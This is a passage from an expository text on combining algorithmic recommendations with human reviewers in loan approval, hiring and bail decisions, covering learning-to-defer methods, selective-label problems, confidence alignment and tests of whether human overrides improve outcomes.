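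Officers also lose the right to override the software's cases. A bank could restore this right for rare emergencies without much harm to learning. If officers override the software on at most 1 percent of all applicants, each of the four averages in the condition changes by at most 0.01. Then δ is at most 0.04, which adds at most 400 to the regret bound over 10,000 applications.

### Learning to defer

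In learning to defer, the software learns both who should decide each case and what to decide when it keeps the case. It can do this because it treats the reviewer as fixed. For each applicant, it approves, refuses, or passes the case to the reviewer. A machine policy combines a prediction model with a rule for when to pass a case on, so ten models and ten rules make 100 policies.

A fixed reviewer automatically satisfies policy space independence, since there is only one override policy. The software has K + 1 = 3 possible outputs, and Bordt and von Luxburg give the bound √(8T(K + 1) ln N1), which is about 1,051 for 10,000 applications and 100 policies. This bound is looser than necessary because only the software is learning. Removing the officer's half leaves about 526.

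| Arrangement | Regret bound for 10,000 applications | What the bank gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One side frozen, yes-or-no suggestions | 429 | learning on the frozen side |
| Cases divided by a fixed rule | 607 | suggestions on the officer's cases and overrides on the software's |
| Policy space independence in general | 858 | pairs that work especially well together |
| Learning to defer | 526 to 1,051 | a reviewer who adapts, and overrides on the software's cases |
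| Officer picks among 100 models | 6,070 | none of these, but the guarantee is too weak to use |

Developers usually train such systems on past records instead of live applicants. Each record contains the file x, the decision h that the reviewer made, and the decision y that would have been right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, measure the performance of the whole system by its deferral loss. In its simplest form, this is the average over all records of

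[m(x) ≠ y] × (1 − d(x)) + [h ≠ y] × d(x).

Here m(x) is the software's own decision, and d(x) is 1 if the software passes the case on and 0 if it doesn't. A bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and as 0 otherwise. A record therefore adds 1 to the loss when the software or reviewer deciding it makes a mistake. Developers can weight mistakes differently. In the loan example, refusing someone who would have repaid adds 0.3 to the loss, and approving someone who defaults adds 0.7.

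If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is for the software to defer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right about a given kind of file. If the software is right on 75 percent of those files and the reviewer on 85 percent, the software should defer. It can learn this without access to the interview, because the reviewer's track record already reflects the interview's value.

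### Why training uses a substitute loss

The deferral loss counts mistakes, so it is awkward to minimise directly. A tiny change in a model's settings usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged and occasionally changes it by one. Standard training methods change the settings a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the loss, but this loss is flat almost everywhere, so it gives them no direction to follow. Developers therefore minimise a smoother function, called a surrogate loss, and hope that the result also has a low deferral loss.

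Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as a third answer beside "approve" and "refuse". The model gives each answer a share q, and the three shares add up to 1. The loss for one record is

−ln(q of the right decision) − [h = y] × ln(q of deferring).

Training on a case that the officer got right raises the shares of both the right decision and deferring. If the officer got it wrong, training raises only the share of the right decision. For cases where approving is right 75 percent of the time and the officer is right 85 percent of the time, the shares with unlimited data settle at 0.75/1.85 ≈ 0.41 for approving, 0.14 for refusing and 0.46 for deferring. Deferring has the largest share, so the software correctly passes these cases to the officer.

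Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising the surrogate leads to the same decisions as minimising the deferral loss if the data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough to represent any function. This property is called consistency. An earlier loss from 2018 lacked it, and in their tests on images, software trained with that loss learned never to defer.

Real models are not that flexible. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed a simple problem that two linear rules, one for deciding and one for deferring, can solve without errors. (A linear rule takes a weighted sum of the facts in the file and compares it with a cutoff.) The existing methods all failed to find a good pair. The researchers also proposed a surrogate that finds an error-free pair if the model family contains one, but they could not show that it was consistent in the older sense.

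Mao and colleagues found surrogates with both properties for a single human expert in 2024, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) did the same for systems that choose among several experts, such as a bank's loan officers.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that a surrogate can have these guarantees and still train badly. It examines the extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss to several experts, which adds one term for every expert who was right. If 15 of 20 officers would have decided a case correctly, that case gets 16 times as much weight in training as a case that none of them would have got right. An alternative that rewards only one correct expert per case can lower the model's score for a specialist who is right but currently ranks second. The researchers propose estimating each expert's reliability separately,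 which did better than the additive loss in all 36 matched comparisons on images of clothing.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil et al., 2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and what extra information to obtain for that expert, such as further details of a transaction. This information can depend on which expert receives it, but the experts still don't learn.

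The obvious surrogate for this problem multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information, and it can pick the wrong expert. Suppose one expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, because the information is expensive, while a colleague has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert with no extra information. One version of the product loss rates the first expert at 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 and the colleague at 0.40, so it chooses the colleague. The first expert's rating is worse because it includes the 0.90 for an option that nobody would use.

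### Computing time and data

Finding a good deferral rule can take an impractical amount of computing time even when a perfect one exists. Mozannar and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a pair of linear rules that does noticeably better than a coin toss, even if some pair makes no errors. The proof assumes that the complexity classes NP and RP differ, as most computer scientists believe. Without deferral, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an error-free linear rule if one exists.

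The proof uses a reviewer who refuses everyone. An applicant then gets a loan only if one linear rule approves and the other doesn't defer, so the task is to find two linear rules and require an applicant to satisfy both. Earlier work had shown that this is hard, though that result too is for the worst case. The same study gives an exact method that needs two yes-or-no variables per record, and commercial software can run it on data sets of moderate size.

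Learning requires less data if the list of candidate policies is short. With 100 candidates and 10,000 complete records, a standard calculation shows with 95 percent confidence that the policy with the fewest errors on the records has a true error rate within about 0.041 of the best candidate's. However, complete records are hard to collect because each needs both the reviewer's decision and the right answer.

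One way to use fewer of the reviewer's decisions is to train the most accurate model first, without them, and then learn when to defer. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) analysed how much accuracy this can lose. A simple model trained to be accurate on everyone may use its limited flexibility on applicants whom the officer would handle anyway. In the worst case, training in stages raises the error rate by at least 1/(D + 1), where D measures the flexibility of the model family (its VC dimension). For linear rules on ten facts, D is 11, so the minimum increase is about 8 percentage points. This minimum is smaller for more flexible models.

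With little data, either joint or staged training can do better. In Mozannar and Sontag's test with 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, joint training reached 70 percent accuracy and a staged method reached 62 percent. But when Charusaie and colleagues had the expert's answers for only a small part of the images, the staged method did better because it could use the remaining images to train its classifier.

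Charusaie and colleagues also showed that choosing which cases to ask the human about can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. With randomly chosen cases, the number needed for an error of ε grows roughly like (1/ε²) × ln(1/ε). With well-chosen cases, it grows roughly like ln(1/ε). Halving ε from 0.05 to 0.025 multiplies the first quantity by about five and the second by only about 1.2. This reduction depends on an error-free policy existing and on a model being able to predict exactly where the human goes wrong. Both are strong assumptions, and the second is unlikely to hold for loan officers.

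### What a deferral system loses

Almost all of this work simulates the reviewer or uses recorded answers. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, the "expert" is perfect on some kinds of image and guesses on the others. Another test samples from answers that online workers had already given. Neither expert can respond to the system the way a loan officer can. Once the software handles the easy files, the officer sees only difficult ones, knows that the software has passed them on, and may become more careful or more tired. If the officer's accuracy on some kind of file falls from 85 to 70 percent while the software's stays at 75, the software should stop deferring those files. Making that change requires retraining the software on new decisions, and the officer's behavior can then change again.

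The officer also never sees the cases that the software decides. Any private information about those applicants goes unused, and nobody catches a plainly wrong decision. Under the AI Act, a European lender will eventually have to let somebody override these decisions. If officers start to override them regularly and learn from the results, the software's decisions become suggestions and the original problem returns.

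A deferral system can also treat groups less equally than either the classifier or the human would alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested a system that flags hate speech and offensive language in tweets, measuring how much more often it wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but rose to 0.45 when a staged method divided the tweets between them. A bank should check the decisions of the whole system, since testing the software and the officers separately would not reveal such a gap.

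### Keeping the override but aligning the machine's confidence

Another restriction leaves every decision to the reviewer. In the arrangement that Corvelo Benz and colleagues studied, the machine is fixed and shows its confidence that the applicant will repay, and only the reviewer learns. If the reviewer has H levels of confidence and the machine has B, the lower bound given earlier is of order √(H × B × T).

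Suppose H is 4 and B is 10. If the 40 combinations are equally common, each occurs about 250 times in 10,000 applications. From 250 cases, an officer cannot reliably detect a gap between approving and refusing much smaller than 1/√250 ≈ 0.063. On the hardest problems, the gap is about that size in every combination. The officer loses about 0.063 × 250 ≈ 16 in each combination, or about 632 overall, which equals √(4 × 10 × 10,000).

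The officer can learn faster if the machine's confidence is aligned with their own. This is the condition mentioned earlier, that more confidence on either side never goes with a lower chance of repayment. In the notation of the study,

P(repays | h, b) ≤ P(repays | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

where h and b are the officer's and the machine's confidence. The following invented repayment rates satisfy the condition:

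| | Machine's score is low | Machine's score is medium | Machine's score is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer is doubtful | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| Officer is confident | 55% | 80% | 95% |

Approving is worthwhile when the rate is above 70 percent. The rates in each row never fall from left to right, so once one is above 70 percent, all those to its right are too. The best override policy therefore sets a cutoff in each row. A doubtful officer should approve only high scores, and a confident one should approve medium and high scores. Each row has four possible cutoffs, so alignment reduces the number of override policies to consider from 2⁶ = 64 to 4² = 16.

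Calibration, the usual standard for a score, does not guarantee this. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of applicants with a score of 80 percent repay. That figure averages over applicants the officer doubts and applicants the officer trusts. Among those the officer doubts, a high score could still be a worse sign than a medium one, perhaps because some applicants have dishonestly polished their files.

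Cutoffs also let the officer learn more from each outcome. A default by an applicant with a score of 60 counts against every cutoff that would have approved the loan. The proof relies on the classical Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in estimating a whole distribution at once. With 1,000 observations, there is at most a 1.4 percent chance that the estimated share of scores below a cutoff is off by more than 5 percentage points for even one cutoff. This bound is the same whether the machine uses ten different scores or a million.

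Under alignment, regret is then at most of order √(H × T × log T), which does not depend on B, the number of possible machine scores. For four levels of confidence and 10,000 applications, this is about 607, leaving out the unknown constant. The corresponding lower bound without alignment is 632 for ten machine scores, 2,000 for 100 and 6,325 for 1,000. Alignment therefore matters mainly when the machine's scores are fine-grained.

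Corvelo Benz and colleagues state another bound that doesn't depend on H, of order √(T log T), provided that H is small compared with (log T)². But the last step of their proof contains the fourth root of H, so the bound is free of H only if the number of levels stays fixed as T grows.

The study leaves to future work the case of lenders, who don't find out whether refused applicants would have repaid, but EXP4 already gives a guarantee for this case. With four confidence levels and ten scores, there are 11⁴ = 14,641 combinations of cutoffs, and EXP4's regret bound is 619. The bound rises to 1,053 if all 2⁴⁰ override policies are allowed.

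If the machine suggests only yes or no, the officer's task is already small, because four levels of confidence and two suggestions make eight combinations. Alignment lowers the EXP4 bound from 471 to 419, so a bank that shows its officers only yes or no has little reason to work on alignment.

### Tests on two sets of human decisions

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the idea on data from two earlier experiments. In one, 703 people predicted the outcome of a card game and stated their confidence before and after seeing the machine's. The experimenters varied the alignment by showing each group a different mix of cards, and for one group they adjusted the machine's confidence to improve the alignment. The other data set contains 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks: dating a painting, detecting sarcasm, recognising a US city from a picture, and judging from census data whether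 a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The researchers sorted people's confidence into four levels and replayed the cases in random order, 100 times for each group and task. They compared three learning algorithms that look for cutoffs with one that learns about every combination separately. Although no group or task had perfect alignment, the three cutoff algorithms found the best policy and had lower regret than the fourth in all four card-game groups and three of the four other tasks.

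The exception was the census task, where the chance of a high income did not rise steadily with the machine's confidence. This is a concern for lenders, because judging income from a file is the task most like judging a loan application. The tests replayed recorded confidence levels to an algorithm, so they show that the data contained enough information to learn good cutoffs quickly, but not that the participants would have learned them.

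A bank can measure alignment before relying on it by recording its officers' confidence before they see the score and comparing it with later outcomes. The study also bounds the loss from imperfect alignment, which is at most 0.3 times the largest violation of the condition with the loan payoffs used here. If applicants who should be at least as likely to repay as some other group are 10 percentage points less likely, the best cutoffs lose at most 0.03 per applicant compared with the best possible override policy.

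If the violations are too large, the bank can adjust the scores with existing methods, but both the measurement and the adjustment will be less reliable if officers report their confidence carelessly. The guarantee also assumes that the model and its alignment stay fixed. After retraining, the same score may mean something different, so the bank has to check the alignment again before its officers can rely on their old cutoffs.

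## Getting outcome data when refused applicants are not observed

Measuring alignment and retraining a model both require data on who repaid, but a bank has such data only for the loans it granted. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while consulting for a microlending company. Repayment records showed whether the model was right to reject applicants whom loan officers had approved, but there were no such records for applicants whom the model would have approved and officers had refused.

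### Profit or correct decisions

How much the missing outcomes matter depends on how the bank defines payoff. So far a repaid loan has counted as 1, a default as 0 and a refusal as 0.7 on average. If the bank measures profit relative to the safer use of its money, these payoffs become 0.3, −0.7 and 0. It could instead score each correct decision as 1 and each mistake as 0.

| Decision | What the applicant does, or would have done | Profit compared with refusing | Correct decision |
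|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | repay | 0.3 | 1 |
| Approve | default | −0.7 | 0 |
| Refuse | repay | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | default | 0 | 1 |

If the payoff is profit, refusing an applicant has a known payoff of zero. The bank then learns the payoff of every decision it makes, so it has bandit feedback and the earlier bounds apply. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) models job interviews in the same way. The firm's payoff is zero if it doesn't interview an applicant. If it does, the payoff is 1 if it hires the applicant and 0 if it doesn't, minus the cost of the interview in either case.

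If the payoff is based on correct decisions, the bank can't tell the last two rows of the table apart. EXP4 needs a payoff after every decision but gets none after a refusal, so its bound doesn't apply without modification.

The bank can work around the missing outcomes by subtracting from each payoff what refusing the same applicant would have earned. The amount subtracted is the same for every policy, so the differences between policies don't change. A refusal now counts as 0, and an approval counts as 1 if the applicant repays and −1 if not. The bank can observe all three payoffs. The range of payoffs doubles, so the bound also doubles, from 429 to 858 for 100 policies and 10,000 applications. The bank can therefore learn which policy makes more correct decisions, although it never finds out how many of its own decisions are correct.

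Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that their lower bound also holds when a bank sees a loan's outcome only if it grants the loan. Nobody has yet shown the same for the gain from aligned confidence, and the method for achieving that gain can't score its cutoffs when an applicant is refused.

For universities, a more basic difficulty is agreeing on which outcome to measure. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes a classic study of graduate admissions in which a simple sum of grades, test scores and the rigor of the applicant's college predicted first-year performance better than the professors' overall ratings did. But a professor who wants original researchers may not accept first-year performance as the measure of a correct decision, and complete data on every refused applicant wouldn't settle that disagreement. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017),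 in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, warn that a rule that does better on one narrow dimension of admissions or hiring doesn't necessarily improve welfare overall.

The disagreement also means that the bandit model doesn't fit the university, because in that model the machine and the reviewer share one payoff. The model also gives a refusal a known payoff of zero, which is wrong here because places are limited and refusing one applicant usually means admitting another.

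### What overrides do to the data

Suppose the bank's software suggests approving 600 of 1,000 applicants and refusing 400. The officer overrides 60 of the approvals and 80 of the refusals.

| | Software suggests approve | Software suggests refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Officer approves, bank sees the outcome | 540 | 80 |
| Officer refuses, bank sees nothing | 60 | 320 |

Without the officer, the bank would have 600 outcomes, all for applicants the software approved. With the officer, it has 620, because overriding the software's refusals added 80 outcomes and overriding its approvals removed 60.

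The extra outcomes can mislead whoever retrains the software. Suppose the 400 applicants in the right-hand column are self-employed people whose files look alike. As with the electrician, the officer approves only those who bring a good letter.

| | Applicants | Would repay | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good letter | 80 | 72 | approve |
| No good letter | 320 | 128 | refuse |
| All | 400 | 200 | |

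Half of the 400 applicants would repay, below the 70 percent needed to make a loan worthwhile. The bank has repayment records only for the 80 with letters, and 90 percent of those repaid. The letters aren't in the file, so a model retrained on these records will predict a 90 percent chance of repayment for every such applicant and suggest approving them all.

If the officer checks only refusals and follows approvals, the bank lends to all 400 and its average payoff falls from 0.74 to 0.50. After training on these outcomes, the next model suggests refusing. The officer then goes back to approving refused applicants who have letters, and the recorded repayment rate is again 90 percent. A bank that retrains only on its latest batch will alternate between suggesting approval and suggesting refusal forever. Pooling all past batches only slows the cycle. The combined repayment rate is 57 percent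 after the bad batch, but each later batch adds 80 applicants approved because of their letters. After five of those batches, the rate is 72 percent and the model approves everyone again.

If the officer switches to checking approvals, the average stays at 0.74, because the same 80 people get loans. But the records then show 90 percent in every batch, and nothing corrects the model. This becomes a problem when somebody relies on that figure, for example by dropping the interview for "safe" files.

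Overriding approvals biases the records in the same direction. If 85 percent of the 540 repay and only 30 percent of the 60 the officer refused would have, the recorded repayment rate for the software's approvals is 85 percent, when the true rate is 79.5 percent. The better the officer's private information, the more the records overstate how well the files predict repayment.

Li and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring. A model recommends interviewing 50 theater majors, but recruiters interview only five, who are better than the rest in ways the data don't record. The model then overestimates theater majors and recommends more of them. Some developers avoid this by recording everyone the firm didn't interview as a failure, but that underestimates applicants just as badly. In the loan example, it would give a repayment rate of 72/400, or 18 percent.

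Retraining data can be bad even when no reviewer is involved. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies repeated retraining where a published model decides alone, and it describes using only the accepted cases as naive.

The bandit methods avoid this problem because they score each suggestion by the profit that follows it instead of predicting repayment. With an officer who checks only refusals, suggesting "refuse" on these files yields an average profit of 0.74 and suggesting "approve" yields 0.50, so EXP4 would learn to suggest refusing, as long as the officer's behavior didn't change.

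### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

A bank that wants to predict repayment can learn something about refused applicants from the differences between its officers. Suppose it randomly assigns self-employed applicants with similar files to a strict or a lenient officer. The two officers then see groups that are alike on average, and an applicant whom the strict officer would refuse might get a loan from the lenient one.

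| Per 100 self-employed applicants | Strict officer | Lenient officer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 20 | 60 |
| Repaid | 18 | 42 |
| Defaulted | 2 | 18 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 80 | 40 |

The bank doesn't know how many applicants in either group would have repaid, but the number is about the same in both. The lenient officer therefore turned away 24 fewer good applicants, but also had 16 more defaults. With the loan payoffs, the lenient officer gains 24 × 0.3 = 7.2 and loses 16 × 0.7 = 11.2, so the strict officer does better by 0.04 per applicant. D'Amour explains a similar theorem for trials that compare reviewers with and without a machine's help. We can calculate the exact difference between the two groups' losses from errors, even though we can't calculate either group's total.

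The theorem assumes that an outcome depends only on the decision, not on who made it or how. This assumption would fail if the lenient officer also phoned borrowers to remind them of payments.

The same idea can test a model, using a method that *The Selective Labels Problem* calls contraction. Suppose that across all kinds of applicants, a lenient officer approves 800 of 1,000, with 120 defaults, and a strict one approves 600 of 1,000, with 70 defaults. The test removes the 200 of the lenient officer's loans that the model rates as riskiest. If 50 of the remaining 600 defaulted, the model has picked out bad risks better than the strict officer did at the same approval rate.

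Contraction can show what would happen if the model refused some of the people whom the lenient officer approved, but not what would happen if it approved any of the 200 whom that officer refused. The model also benefits from any private information that the lenient officer used to refuse those 200. Kleinberg and colleagues, who used this kind of comparison on bail judges in New York, checked whether the most lenient judges were especially good at screening out bad risks and found that this did not explain their results.

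Random assignment of cases to reviewers matters just as much. In New York, cases went to whichever judge was working, so Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. They used 577 such groups, with an average of 909 cases and about 13 judges each. Banks often let loan officers specialise or keep their own customers, in which case a difference in repayment between officers may reflect their customers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* develops related tools for measuring overrides.

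### Exact answers and ranges

To retrain its software, the bank needs the repayment rate among all self-employed applicants. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when random assignment reveals it. For two officers, their exact formula divides the extra repaid loans by the extra approvals:

(42 − 18) / (60 − 20) = 0.60.

The true rate in the example is 0.50. The formula gives the rate among the extra 40 people whom the lenient officer approved, who are better risks than the 40 whom both officers refuse. It gives the right rate for everyone only under a further condition, which Chen and colleagues prove is both necessary and sufficient. The condition holds, for instance, if the file contains everything that helps predict repayment, or if private information raises every officer's chance of approving by the same amount.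 Neither is true in the example, and Chen and colleagues say the condition is often implausible.

Without it, the data give only a range. The repayment rate is 42 percent if all 40 people whom the lenient officer refused would have defaulted, and 82 percent if all would have repaid. The strict officer's figures alone would give 18 to 98 percent. The two ends of the range can also come from different officers. If a third officer approves 50 of 100 applicants and 45 of them repay, the lower end rises to 45 percent, even though this officer is stricter than the lenient one. D'Amour describes the same method and notes that it gives a narrower range than relying on the most lenient reviewer alone.

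A range from 42 to 82 percent includes the 70 percent cutoff, so it doesn't determine whether the software should suggest approving or refusing. Chen and colleagues propose choosing the option with the smaller worst-case loss. With the loan payoffs, approving everyone would be 0.28 per applicant worse than refusing everyone if the true rate is 42 percent. Refusing everyone would be 0.12 per applicant worse than approving everyone if the true rate is 82 percent. By this rule, the software should suggest refusing, which is correct in this example.

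They tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten officers, assigned each loan to one at random, and hid the outcome if that officer refused it. The more these officers relied on information outside the file, the more the new methods gained over training on the visible outcomes alone. The usual correction, which gives more weight to approved applicants whose files resemble those of refused ones, did about as well as no correction. The method based on ranges beat the exact formula even when the formula's condition held, perhaps because the formula's ratio is hard to estimate. The test is easier than real lending because the data include only loans that a real lender had approved.

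*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only ranges when the decision-maker sees more than the recorded data. Exact answers are possible if, among people with the same file, approval is unrelated to the outcome, and if every kind of file has some chance of approval. An officer who reads letters that are not in the file violates the first assumption, and a bank that never lends to some group violates the second.

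### Approving doubtful cases in order to learn

The most direct remedy is to grant some loans in order to learn whether the applicants repay. The bank in the example needs to find out that its self-employed applicants repay 50 percent of the time, not more than 70 percent. By the earlier rule of thumb, 25 loans to randomly chosen applicants are about enough to detect this gap of 0.2. Compared with leaving the choice to the officer, each loan costs 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24, so the 25 loans cost 6. Lending to all 400 because of the misleading records would cost 96.

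The officer must not screen these 25 people. Otherwise only the five or so with good letters get loans, and the records show 90 percent again. A European lender that has to keep the override could ask officers to use it on such loans only to correct obvious errors.

Random approvals spend money on cases the bank already knows a lot about. Li and colleagues studied a more selective way of exploring, using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés. The study compared the recruiters' choices with those of two models trained on applications from 2016 and 2017 and then applied to 39,947 later ones. One model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, much as MOSS does, and so favoured people whose backgrounds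 were rare in its data. Both models were retrained as new outcomes came in.

| Who chooses the interviews | Share of those chosen who are hired | Share of those chosen who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model that only predicts | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model that also explores | 27% | 24.3% |

Exploring produced no net benefit within the 16 months of the comparison, although by the end the two models were choosing equally good applicants. It did help in a simulation in which the quality of Black applicants rose steadily during 2018. The exploring model detected the rise much sooner because the other model selected very few Black applicants for interviews.

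The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, since the company never interviewed many of the applicants they chose. Li and colleagues filled the gaps using the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. This correction fails when reviewers have private information, but these recruiters had very little, since they never met the applicants and saw almost the same standardised fields as the models. The models could also retrain only on those of their choices whom the company had interviewed, so the study was a replay of old records, not a live trial. The outcome it measured was the company's own hiring decision, and only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a job performance rating.

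### Inconsistent reviewers as a natural experiment

Inconsistent reviewers do some exploration without planning to. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) models a recruiter who is biased against the better type of candidate but sometimes picks one anyway, for irrelevant reasons such as the weather or a sports result. These picks provide outcome data that a consistently biased recruiter would never produce.

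A model can correct the recruiter's bias only if the recruiter's choices are noisy enough. Suppose the better type of candidate passes the interview 60 percent of the time and the other type 30 percent, and the recruiter repeatedly chooses between one of each. As in Cowgill's model, the records show only who received an offer, so candidates the recruiter passed over look the same as those who failed. If the recruiter picks the better type 20 percent of the time, 100 choices lead to 12 offers for the better type and 24 for the other, and a model trained on these records will copy the bias. If the recruiter picks the better type 40 percent of the time, the better type gets 24 offers and the other 18, and the model will correct the bias. The two types get equal numbers of offers when the recruiter picks the better type one third of the time, so the model corrects the bias only above that rate.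 A firm that also records whom it interviewed can recover the pass rates of 60 and 30 percent at any level of noise, given enough candidates.

Cowgill tested such a model in a field experiment on hiring software engineers, in which the algorithm overrode recruiters' choices at random. Candidates picked only by the machine were 14 percent more likely to pass a double-blind interview and get an offer than those picked by both, and 18 percent more likely to accept an offer. The gains came mostly from candidates whom recruiters had usually rejected but had judged inconsistently. Cowgill notes that such noise in recruiters' decisions is a less efficient way to explore than a bandit method and may never remove a bias completely.

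This remedy works only if the unusual approvals are unrelated to the applicant's quality. If an officer approves some self-employed applicants because he is in a good mood, they are a fair sample of such applicants. Approving them because of a letter produces the misleading sample of 80 instead, and the bank's records look the same in both cases.

Randomly assigning applicants to officers makes it possible to test whether the officers are using real information. If they are, then among applicants with similar files, those approved by a strict officer should repay more often than those approved by a lenient one. In the loan example they do, at 90 percent against 70. Li and colleagues ran this test on the company's recruiters. The most lenient quarter passed at least 50 percent more applicants than the strictest quarter, but the strict recruiters' picks were no more likely to be hired. Retraining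 on reviewers' choices would therefore not be very risky for the company, but it would be for the bank.

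## Testing whether overrides improve decisions

Officers who have information the software lacks can still make bad overrides, because they may also act on hunches, moods or irrelevant facts. To find out whether overrides help, a bank has to compare what it earned with what it would have earned without them.

### Three results to compare

For the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, the software suggested approving 600 and refusing 400. The officer overrode 60 of the approvals and 80 of the refusals. As before, a repaid loan counts as a gain of 0.3, a default as a loss of 0.7, and a refusal as 0.

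| | Loans granted | Repaid | Defaulted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's actual decisions | 620 | 531 | 89 | 97 |
| Every suggestion followed | 600 | 477 | 123 | 57 |
| As many overrides, chosen at random | 620 | 469 | 151 | 35 |

In the last row, the bank picks 60 approvals and 80 refusals at random and reverses them. It earns less than it would by following the software, because the software's suggestions contain useful information.

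The random row helps to diagnose a poor result. An officer who earns 45 does worse than the software but better than chance, so they can tell to some extent which suggestions are wrong but may override too often. An officer who earns 20 does worse than if they had picked cases to override at random, and the bank should find out what they are reacting to.

The bank can fill in only part of the table from its own records. Of the 80 people whom the officer approved against the software's advice, 72 repaid, so these overrides gained 72 × 0.3 − 8 × 0.7 = 16. The other 60 overrides were refusals, and the bank never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. In the example, only 18 of them would have, so the refusals saved 24. But the bank can tell only that the result was somewhere between a loss of 18 and a saving of 42.

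A randomised trial avoids this gap. The bank sends half its applicants to officers who may override freely, and half to officers who follow the suggestion unless it is plainly wrong. The bank can observe the average profit in both groups because a refusal always counts as 0. With the figures in the table, the averages would be about 0.097 and 0.057 per applicant, and a trial with 900 applicants in each group would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For the random row, the bank also needs to know what it would earn by lending to applicants the software refuses, which it can estimate from a small number of randomly granted loans.

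This trial measures the officers' performance as a group. If 20 officers split the 140 overrides evenly, each makes seven, which is far too few to distinguish an officer's skill from luck.

### Why agreement and accuracy mislead

Many institutions track how often reviewers agree with the machine because this number is easy to get. In the example, the officer and the lottery both agree with the software on 86 percent of applicants, but the lottery earns only about a third as much as the officer. An officer who always agrees with the software earns 57, which is between the two.

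In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterwards. The increased agreement brought little benefit, since misconduct by released defendants hardly changed.

The share of correct decisions can mislead too, because it treats all mistakes as equally serious. In the earlier group of self-employed applicants, of whom 60 percent would repay, approving everyone is correct 60 percent of the time and refusing everyone only 40 percent, but refusing everyone earns more. The problem is worse when one outcome is rare. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, points out that if fewer than 5 percent of people reoffend,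 a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 percent of the time.

A low default rate is weak evidence that a reviewer chooses borrowers well, since a reviewer can achieve one by approving only the safest applicants. A fair test has to separate how many applicants a reviewer approves from how well the reviewer chooses them.

### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang ran such a test in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 62 judges in a large US city who decide whether defendants go free until trial. By law, the judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and past convictions, then recommends release or detention. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and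 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

Some judges released just over 70 percent of defendants and others more than 95 percent. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

1. Take the judge's release rate, say 80 percent, and the misconduct rate among the people the judge released.
2. Find the 80 percent of all defendants with the lowest risk scores. These are the people whom the algorithm would release.
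3. Estimate the misconduct rate for this whole group, including the members whom judges detained.
4. Subtract this rate from the judge's. If the result is positive, the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

The result is zero for a judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is risky and differs only in wanting to release more or fewer people.

Step 3 has to account for selective labels, since nobody knows what detained people would have done if released. The court's shift system assigned cases to judges almost at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. For each group of defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. Many judges released nearly everyone in the low-risk groups, so the researchers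 usually didn't have to extend the line far.

An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10 percent did better. The 2025 journal version gives the same shares. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

The researchers also estimated that 69 percent of judges did worse than a lottery that releases the same share of defendants regardless of risk. The lottery is easier to beat than random overrides, which would leave most of the algorithm's recommendations in place. The misconduct rate among people the judges released was 15.9 percent, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7 percent if the court had released everyone.

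The standard error is about 6 percentage points for the 90 percent estimate and 14 for the 69 percent estimate, so the data can't rule out that no judge beat the algorithm, or that fewer than half did worse than the lottery. The evidence that judges differ in skill is stronger, because their results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half.

### What set the better judges apart

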